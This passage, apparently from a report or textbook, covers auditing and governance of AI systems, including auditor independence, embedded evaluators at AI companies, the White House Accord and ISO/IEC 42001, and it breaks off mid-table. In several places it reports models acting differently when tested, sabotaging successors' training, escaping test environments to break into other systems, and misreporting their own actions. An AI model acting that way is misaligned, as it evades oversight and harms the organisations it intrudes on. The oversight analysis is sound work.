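The US energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that did not appear in its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost more than the audit fee if it offended Enron's managers.

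Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Independent directors, rather than managers, must hire the auditor. The partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the company's chief executive or chief financial officer, the firm must wait a year before auditing the company again.

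The Act also created an overseer of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), funded by compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies.

Companies still pay their own auditors. In 46% of the audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

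The refund shop already follows one of these rules, because its board, rather than the team that built the agent, hired the auditor. It would break the spirit of another if the auditor had also helped write the agent's instructions.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment changes results comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must have a yearly pollution audit, and they traditionally chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. They picked about half of the factories at random and made four changes there:

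- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The other factories kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come only from having better auditors.

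The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between factories. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

Random assignment and back-checks work well together because random assignment lowers the fine needed to deter false reports. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $50,000 in future profit from the refund shop, but only if this year's report is favourable. An overseer repeats 20% of audits and catches every false report among them, and an auditor who is caught loses the client and pays a fine. A false report then has an 80% chance of keeping the $50,000, an average gain of $40,000, so the fine has to exceed $200,000 before lying loses money on average. If the overseer also assigns next year's auditor at random, a favourable report earns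 the auditor nothing extra, and even a small fine is enough.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. It also depended on measurements that someone else could repeat. An overseer could likewise repeat a test of the refund agent, provided the shop had kept the same version of the model and its instructions. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether the agent treats customers fairly. The Gujarat results are therefore a strong reason to change who appoints and pays AI auditors, mainly for audits of numerical claims.

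### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, the bias audit law on which Lam and colleagues tried their method, still lets the employer choose any auditor who meets its conditions for independence. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the hiring tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit fee does not count as a financial interest.

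New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that considers its tool a minor aid to recruiters doesn't have to publish anything, and outsiders can't find out how recruiters use it.

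Some employers may also have withheld bad results. Auditors told researchers about clients who paid for an audit and then, on legal advice, did not publish it. A published audit showing that a tool favours men could help a rejected woman sue, while the fines for not publishing start at $500.

The city mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received two complaints in the law's first two years. Job applicants can't easily complain, since they may not know that a tool has ranked them. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline with calls about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one that was not complying, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

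Withholding audit reports can distort the published record even when every auditor is honest, because each extra audit, like a repeated test, gives a faulty system another chance to pass. The refund shop could hire three auditors and publish only the best report. If the shop had to register each audit before it began, readers could see that two reports were missing.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

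An audit under the hiring law also needs very little access, since the auditor can calculate the required figures from a spreadsheet. Audits of frontier AI companies need much more. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from which readers can learn how thoroughly an auditor looked and what kinds of error or deception the audit could have missed. The lower levels have names similar to the accountants' limited and reasonable assurance, but describe different work.

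| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some red teaming, interviews with key staff | Achievable, after early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside the main systems, records of computing use, safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive red teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
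| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models, training data, the right to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as managers make them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that nobody can secretly alter, hardware, inspections at short notice | Several unconnected audit teams, tests of the hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

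The auditor trusts the company less at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company's staff say and could not detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and could notice that a company had published only its most flattering test results, but still assumes that the company is not hiding whole systems. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the audit's reader expects cheating, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety, where each side would need proof that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model.

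Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would get more work if companies followed the recommendations.

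The levels combine several things that can vary independently. For example, an auditor might have deep access for only six weeks, or very limited access for a year. The definitions also concern what the auditor can see, so someone who reads a heavily edited report may still learn little.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors every place where staff use the model, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a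 test.

Outside evaluators' access improved during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord, whose signatories promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

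Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

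In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task and the access that OpenAI considers necessary for it. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

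The fullest published terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), together with Mowshowitz's quotations, and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
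| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, including unfinished ones, with training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, records of earlier runs, safety case documents |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
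| Other limits on publication | METR may discuss redactions but not reveal what they hide | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay gives engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. It could also hold back an awkward finding until after the model it concerns is released, so a fixed limit on the delay would matter to readers.

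Apollo Research's four months and its view of training come close to AAL-2. Transluce's six weeks fit AAL-1, although some of the documents belong to AAL-2. METR's position at Anthropic is the broadest of the three, but METR works there with the company's permission, whereas AAL-3 requires a right to examine anything over several years.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many researchers say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own part of the programme, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also has to approve the members of Transluce's team. The stated reason is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of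 interest. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors removed this kind of influence over who does the checking.

### Two reports on the same acceleration

METR was already working inside Anthropic before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, studying how much AI is speeding up the company's research. They used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers.

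METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence includes scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark. Those scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

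METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October, which covered only narrow categories. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is far better than silence because it shows readers where the gaps are. But a second evaluator could not repeat the analysis the way Gujarat's engineers repeated the pollution readings.

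Access still let METR compare Anthropic's public claim with the private estimate behind it. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR was able to read. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate but gave a different impression, and only someone with both versions could have pointed this out.

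### Evaluators who take no money

Accountants need fees to stay in business, but some AI evaluators refuse them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce also takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

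This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a company can withdraw access as easily as a fee, and losing access would hurt an evaluator whose reputation rests on inside knowledge. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails as a check because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He suggests that accountants with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

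The November report on Anthropic is some evidence against the stronger version of this criticism, since METR publicly disputed the company's wording and disclosed the extent of the redactions. It is weaker evidence of how METR would behave if a finding could stop a release. Frontier AI is also a small field, and an evaluator who had never worked with anyone at a leading company might not understand what they were evaluating.

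Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI. He also mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The auditor of a listed company could not reasonably hold takeover talks with that company and then publish an opinion on it.

To deal with such conflicts, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to use standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for the softest terms. People would have to wait before moving from a company to an auditor, or the reverse. From AAL-2, an auditor should not depend on one client for too much of its income. At AAL-3, the money has to come from somebody other than the audited company, for example through an industry-wide levy like the one that funds the PCAOB.

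### Trade secrets, security and ways to look anyway

Developers give two main reasons for limiting access. The first is competition. Anthropic said it redacted information from METR's report that could help other AI developers move faster. When a British House of Commons committee asked for the full text, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the same grounds. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess.

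This reason is hard to dismiss, because a competitor could copy a training method after reading about it once. It is also unusually convenient for a company when the audit is about how fast it is advancing, because the best evidence will nearly always be something a competitor would want. Anything a parliamentary committee publishes would reach competitors, but Anthropic did not offer the committee a confidential reading.

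The second reason is security. An evaluator with access to unreleased models or descriptions of weak safeguards becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers aren't secure either. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

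In February, METR (2026) described its precautions, starting with limits on who has access to information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

Other industries have ways to let outsiders examine confidential information while limiting how it spreads and is used. Before a merger, the buyer's advisers may read the seller's contracts in a "clean room", a closed physical or digital space. The buyer keeps these advisers, called a "clean team", out of decisions where their knowledge would give the buyer an unfair advantage. An AI company could similarly bring auditors into its offices, lend them monitored computers and show the most sensitive files to only one or two of them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest contracts that make auditors liable for leaks, and say an AI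 system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. The auditors would then have to check how reliable the summaries were.

If the refund shop's auditor tests the supplier's next model, the supplier should not see the test requests either, because it could train the model on them. The auditor could run the requests on the secret model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, and take away only the number of wrong payments. This would hide the requests from the supplier and the model's workings from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this on such hardware, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

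A simpler arrangement is to write two versions of the report. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but it is part of the organisation being examined. Brundage and colleagues would in some cases also send the full report to a regulator. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion from the refusal, as a financial auditor may when a client withholds records.

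### Laws that require an outside audit

All these agreements are voluntary. Illinois has gone furthest in the US towards making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

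California twice came close to requiring annual outside audits. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53, the state's later law on frontier AI, would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

Requiring an annual audit prevents a company from choosing to have none, an option most of the employers in New York had. But an audit done in March would provide little information about a model trained that October unless it also covered the procedures the company applies to every model.

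The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of other plans from legislators, the executive branch and industry. They differ mainly in who would do the checking:

- **Government testers.** A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. The company could not choose its examiner, but the department would need staff who can keep up with the industry.
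- **Licensed private bodies.** Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Developers would have a strong reason to take part. They would also have a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier.
- **Private auditors who follow national guidelines.** The VET AI Act, a Senate bill, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, leaving companies free to decide whether to hire one.
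- **An overseer of auditors.** Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

An overseer could also carry out back-checks. Gujarat's engineers had to sample from hundreds of factories, but so few companies train frontier models that an overseer could repeat part of every audit. The small number of companies also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent, because an auditor with four possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. That is a good reason for the overseer to assign the auditors as well.

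## Governance: who is responsible, who can stop a release, and what a certificate shows

An auditor can report that the refund agent pays too many ineligible requests but can't switch the agent off. Somebody at the shop has to read the report, decide what to do and answer for the result. Governance means settling who makes these decisions, who has which duties and who reports to whom. Without it, a serious finding can sit in an inbox because each manager believes another is dealing with it.

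### The Three Lines Model

The usual template for assigning these duties is the Three Lines Model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, published it in 2020 as a revision of the older "three lines of defence" scheme.

- **First line:** managers and staff who provide the service and run its controls. At the shop, these are the team that built the agent and the clerks who review doubtful cases.
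- **Second line:** specialists in risk, compliance or security who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its judgement. The shop's outside reviewer, an idea borrowed from the banks, belongs here.
- **Third line:** internal auditors, who examine whether the other two lines work.

All three lines answer to a governing body, usually the board. The first two report through the chief executive, who can overrule them. Internal auditors report to the board directly, so the chief executive can't remove a finding from their report. The IIA lets a small firm combine the first and second lines, but expects internal audit to stay independent of management. If the shop's internal auditors wrote its rules for testing agents, somebody else would have to audit those rules.

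The second and third lines add protection only if they do their own checks. If each line misses 20% of serious faults, and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of those faults will get past all three. But if the second and third lines just read the first line's reports, they can't notice a fault that the first line missed, and 20% will still get through.

In 2013, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI company has a similar problem if its safety staff can comment on a launch but can't, in practice, delay it.

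### The White House Accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out a comparable structure for frontier AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a detailed account of the four layers:

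1. Each company runs internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
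4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about breaking into systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

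| Three Lines Model | White House Accord | Refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Layer 1, internal controls | The agent's team and the clerks |
| Second line | Layer 2, internal checking team | The reviewer |
| Third line, internal audit | Also layer 2, apparently | Nobody yet |
| External assurance | Layer 3, auditor or evaluator | The hired auditor |
| Governing body | Layer 4, board committee | The board |

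The team in the second layer both checks the controls and sees to the repairs, two jobs that the IIA keeps apart, so it will end up judging its own repairs. The Accord gives the team a route to the board committee, but Webindia123's account doesn't cover who appoints the team's members, sets their pay or can dismiss them. It also mentions no explicit power to stop a release. The committee has to make sure that the company fixes problems, but the fixes could come before the launch or six months after it.

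A committee's independence also depends on who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who would oversee him.

### Who may assess, and the case for a voluntary start

The Accord doesn't specify who may act as the outside assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define the assessor's qualifications or what independence requires, and has no rule for conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. For example, METR's months inside Anthropic would count, but a consultant's week of reading policy documents might also count.

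Avani Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Strict entry requirements would bring her firm work and shut out some of its competitors, but her description of the gap doesn't depend on that interest. Wheeler (2026), a critic from outside the assessment business, makes the broader complaint in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

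Desai's remedies call for more caution. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of assessors' work. Disclosure would be easy to require at once, but minimum qualifications would be harder because the people who know most about how models misbehave often have no background in assurance, and many assurance professionals have never tested a model. Desai accepts that neither kind of expertise is enough for every part of the job. A rule requiring an existing accreditation could exclude the technical evaluators who have found the most problems.

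The Accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The omission was deliberate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

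*Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive argued for starting this way. Altman conceded that the Accord in some sense "has no real power" but thought it "much better than nothing", because people will point to it and the companies will feel some pressure from one another. He also expected more to be necessary over time. Another advantage is that the companies could begin at once, whereas the audits that Illinois law requires don't start until 2028.

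A voluntary promise can also help regulators act against a company. When seven companies made an earlier set of commitments to the White House in 2023, Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the promised testing and reporting would produce documents the Federal Trade Commission could use as evidence. The commission can act against deceptive practices, so a company that publicly promises an independent assessment and then doesn't get one takes a legal risk, even if the promise was optional.

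In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had by then signed up to those earlier commitments, using public evidence that each had kept them. The average score was just over half of the available points. The average for protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but outsiders could not confirm it.

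Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text is compatible with either view, since it accepts that laws "may make sense" over time. If legislators take Sacks's view, the Accord could delay the rules that would make it enforceable.

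### Deciding whether to release the refund agent

The three-month trial that the shop's auditor examined was itself a release, and the board allowed it before anyone had proved the team's main claim. The test had found six wrong payments in 1,000, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, the shop would lose $3,900 a month to routine errors. With the circuit breaker in place, the shared trick would add an expected $600, for a total of $4,500 a month.

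The shop had three options. To compare them, assume that clerks cost $25 an hour and decide 30 requests an hour. Assume also that 70% of requests are for more than $100 and that the rest average $70.

| Option | Cost in clerks' time | Expected loss if the error rate is 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for two months and test more requests | About $33,000 in total | None during the delay |
| Lower the payment cap from $200 to $100 and send larger requests to clerks | About $11,700 a month | About $850 a month |
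| Accept the risk with the $200 cap | None beyond the doubtful cases | About $4,500 a month |

The lower cap would save the shop about $3,650 a month in losses but cost more than three times as much in wages. Delay would give a good chance of settling the 1% claim, but the result would probably not change the board's decision, because the board can accept the upper end of the existing estimate. Accepting the risk is the cheapest option for the shop, provided that the breaker works. It may not be best for customers, because none of these figures includes people whom the agent wrongly refuses. The reviewer could reasonably insist on testing eligible requests first.

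Somebody has to have the authority to choose, and the shop should assign it before there is an argument about a particular launch.

| Decision | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Halt all payments | Any clerk or engineer on duty | The reviewer has to agree before payments restart |
| Lower the payment cap | The head of refunds | The reviewer has to agree before it goes up again |
| Delay a release | The reviewer | The head of refunds can appeal to the board |
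| Accept a risk within the board's limits | The head of refunds | The reviewer's opinion goes on file, even if it is unfavourable |
| Accept a risk above those limits | The board | The board records its reason for changing the limit |

This arrangement makes it easy to reduce risk and harder to increase it. Junior staff can stop the agent on their own because a needless halt costs much less than a missed trick. A day's halt would delay about 600 honest refunds. If each delay costs the shop $5 in complaints and phone calls, that comes to $3,000, or 1% of the $300,000 that a trick could cost if the breaker failed. A clerk who thinks there is more than a 1% chance that such a trick is spreading should therefore stop the agent. Reprimanding a clerk for a mistaken stop will discourage others from stopping the agent, even though the table allows them to.

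The shop should also write down each decision when it makes it. For the trial, the record might contain:

- the versions of the model, the instructions and the payment tool that the decision covers
- the test result, its margin of error, and a plain statement that the test did not establish the 1% claim
- the expected loss, and the assumption that the monthly chance of a trick is below 3.7%, since a higher chance would take the total above $5,000
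- the name of the person who accepted the risk, and any objection from the reviewer
- an end date, after three months or at the next model update, whichever comes first
- a trigger for an earlier review, such as more than 26 wrong payments in a month

If the true error rate is 0.6%, the chance of reaching that trigger in any month is less than one in a thousand, so it would cause few false alarms. The record also protects the person who signed it. If the agent later loses money, the board can see whether the head of refunds ignored a warning or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

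In the week of the Accord, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ha, 2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*). Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had also paused a training run because the company needed more progress on alignment and on its ability to monitor the model.

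OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, so they are better evidence that it can stop than a policy document would be. They are weaker evidence that it will stop next time. To judge that, an outsider would need to know who set the standard, who could waive it and whether anybody had tried to get it waived. That same week, Basu mentioned a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal safety warnings. Some months after those warnings, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

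### ISO/IEC 42001: a management system for AI

A decision record shows how the shop handled one release, while a management system is meant to make the shop handle every release in a similar way. In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and follows the same pattern as ISO's older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and the environment (ISO 14001).

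The management system follows a cycle called plan, do, check, act. In the planning stage, the shop decides which of its AI systems the management system covers, writes an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses the risks and chooses controls. It must also assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, including customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, but the standard sets no limit on how many such customers there may be. In the "do" stage, the shop runs the controls and keeps records.

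To check, the shop measures results, runs internal audits and has its senior managers review the whole system. Suppose the warehouse finds 40 wrong payments in March, and an internal audit traces most of them to a new instruction about gift cards that went live without a test. The shop then has to act on the cause as well as the error. It could rewrite the instruction to correct this fault, and change the release software to reject any version without a test record, which would prevent another fault like it.

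An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine areas, including staff roles, data, the AI system life cycle, and suppliers. An organisation compares the controls it has chosen with this list and explains the result in a statement of applicability. The organisation can leave out a control if it gives a reason, and it can add its own.

| Subject of the control | The shop's decision | Its reason |
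|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Include | An update could change how the agent applies the policy |
| Suppliers | Include | The shop rents its language model |
| Reporting of concerns by staff | Include | Clerks may notice a trick first |
| Origin of training data | Leave out | The shop doesn't train a model |

The last entry is reasonable, but it doesn't make the training data safe. The shop is relying on its supplier for that, and the entry on suppliers should record what the shop did to find out whether the data is safe. A reader will learn more about what a company's management system covers from the statement of applicability than from the certificate.

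### From certifier to accreditation body

Any organisation can say that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, but to get a certificate it must hire a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In the first, the auditors read the policies, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to check whether the organisation is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. The auditors return at least once a year, and they carry out a full new audit after three years.

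A customer who doesn't trust the shop may not trust the certifier either. Two more standards and another layer of checking deal with this.

| Who | What they check | Main standard they work to |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Its own AI systems and routines | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certification body | The shop's management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| The accreditation body | The certifier's competence and impartiality | ISO/IEC 17011 |

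ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify any kind of management system. For example, it bars them from certifying a system they helped set up as consultants in the previous two years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, notably on what auditors must know. Without that knowledge, an auditor skilled at inspecting factories might accept a test of 1,000 refund requests without asking whether the team had written the agent's instructions using those same requests.

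Most countries have one main accreditation body, and these bodies review one another. In September 2025 UKAS, the British one, was close to accrediting its first seven ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, including Desai's firm, and 12 more had applied. Its assessors were watching certifiers carry out audits in the UK, the US, China and India, which is a better check than reading their manuals.

The chain resembles the regress of mistrust that Michael Power described, since each checker must be checked by another. The chain ends with accreditation bodies reviewing one another. Accreditation also leaves the payment problem unsolved, because the shop still chooses and pays its certifier.

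### What the certificate doesn't cover

The standard requires the shop to define how it will test its AI systems and what results it needs, but it doesn't set a passing result for refund agents. Suppose the shop's rule is to run 1,000 ineligible requests after every update and send the results to the reviewer. After three updates, the error rates are 0.6%, 0.9% and 4%. The first two are within the board's limits. The third is not and would cost $12,000 a month, so the board meets, raises its limit and records its reason. A certifier could find that the shop followed its routine all three times.

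Timing also limits what a certificate can show about a model. The certificate lasts three years, during which the shop's supplier may release a dozen models that the certifier had not seen when it signed. The scope can be narrow too. A company could certify only the department that runs its internal chatbot and put the certification logo on a website that sells something else.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had issued it an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The four cases of models entering other organisations' systems became public in 2026. They don't show that the certifier made a mistake, because nobody had certified that the models would stay inside their test environments. A buyer who took the certificate as a promise about the behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's model, would have misread it. Anthropic's disclosures may even suggest that its management system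 works, since a company with poor routines might never have noticed the incidents.

Like an auditor's tests of controls, the certificate can show that the shop reruns its tests after every change, which makes an earlier test result more useful. But the buyer still needs that result. AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the company AIUC now sell the two kinds of evidence together. According to Desai, their service combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

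### Article 17 of the EU AI Act

Article 17 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, documented in written policies, procedures and instructions. The system must include 13 things, among them procedures for testing before, during and after development, data management, the reporting of serious incidents, and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A small provider can do this on a smaller scale if it still reaches the level of protection the Act requires.

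The duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

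The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act does not list deciding on refunds as a high-risk use. If the shop extended it to judge whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, Article 17 would apply.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
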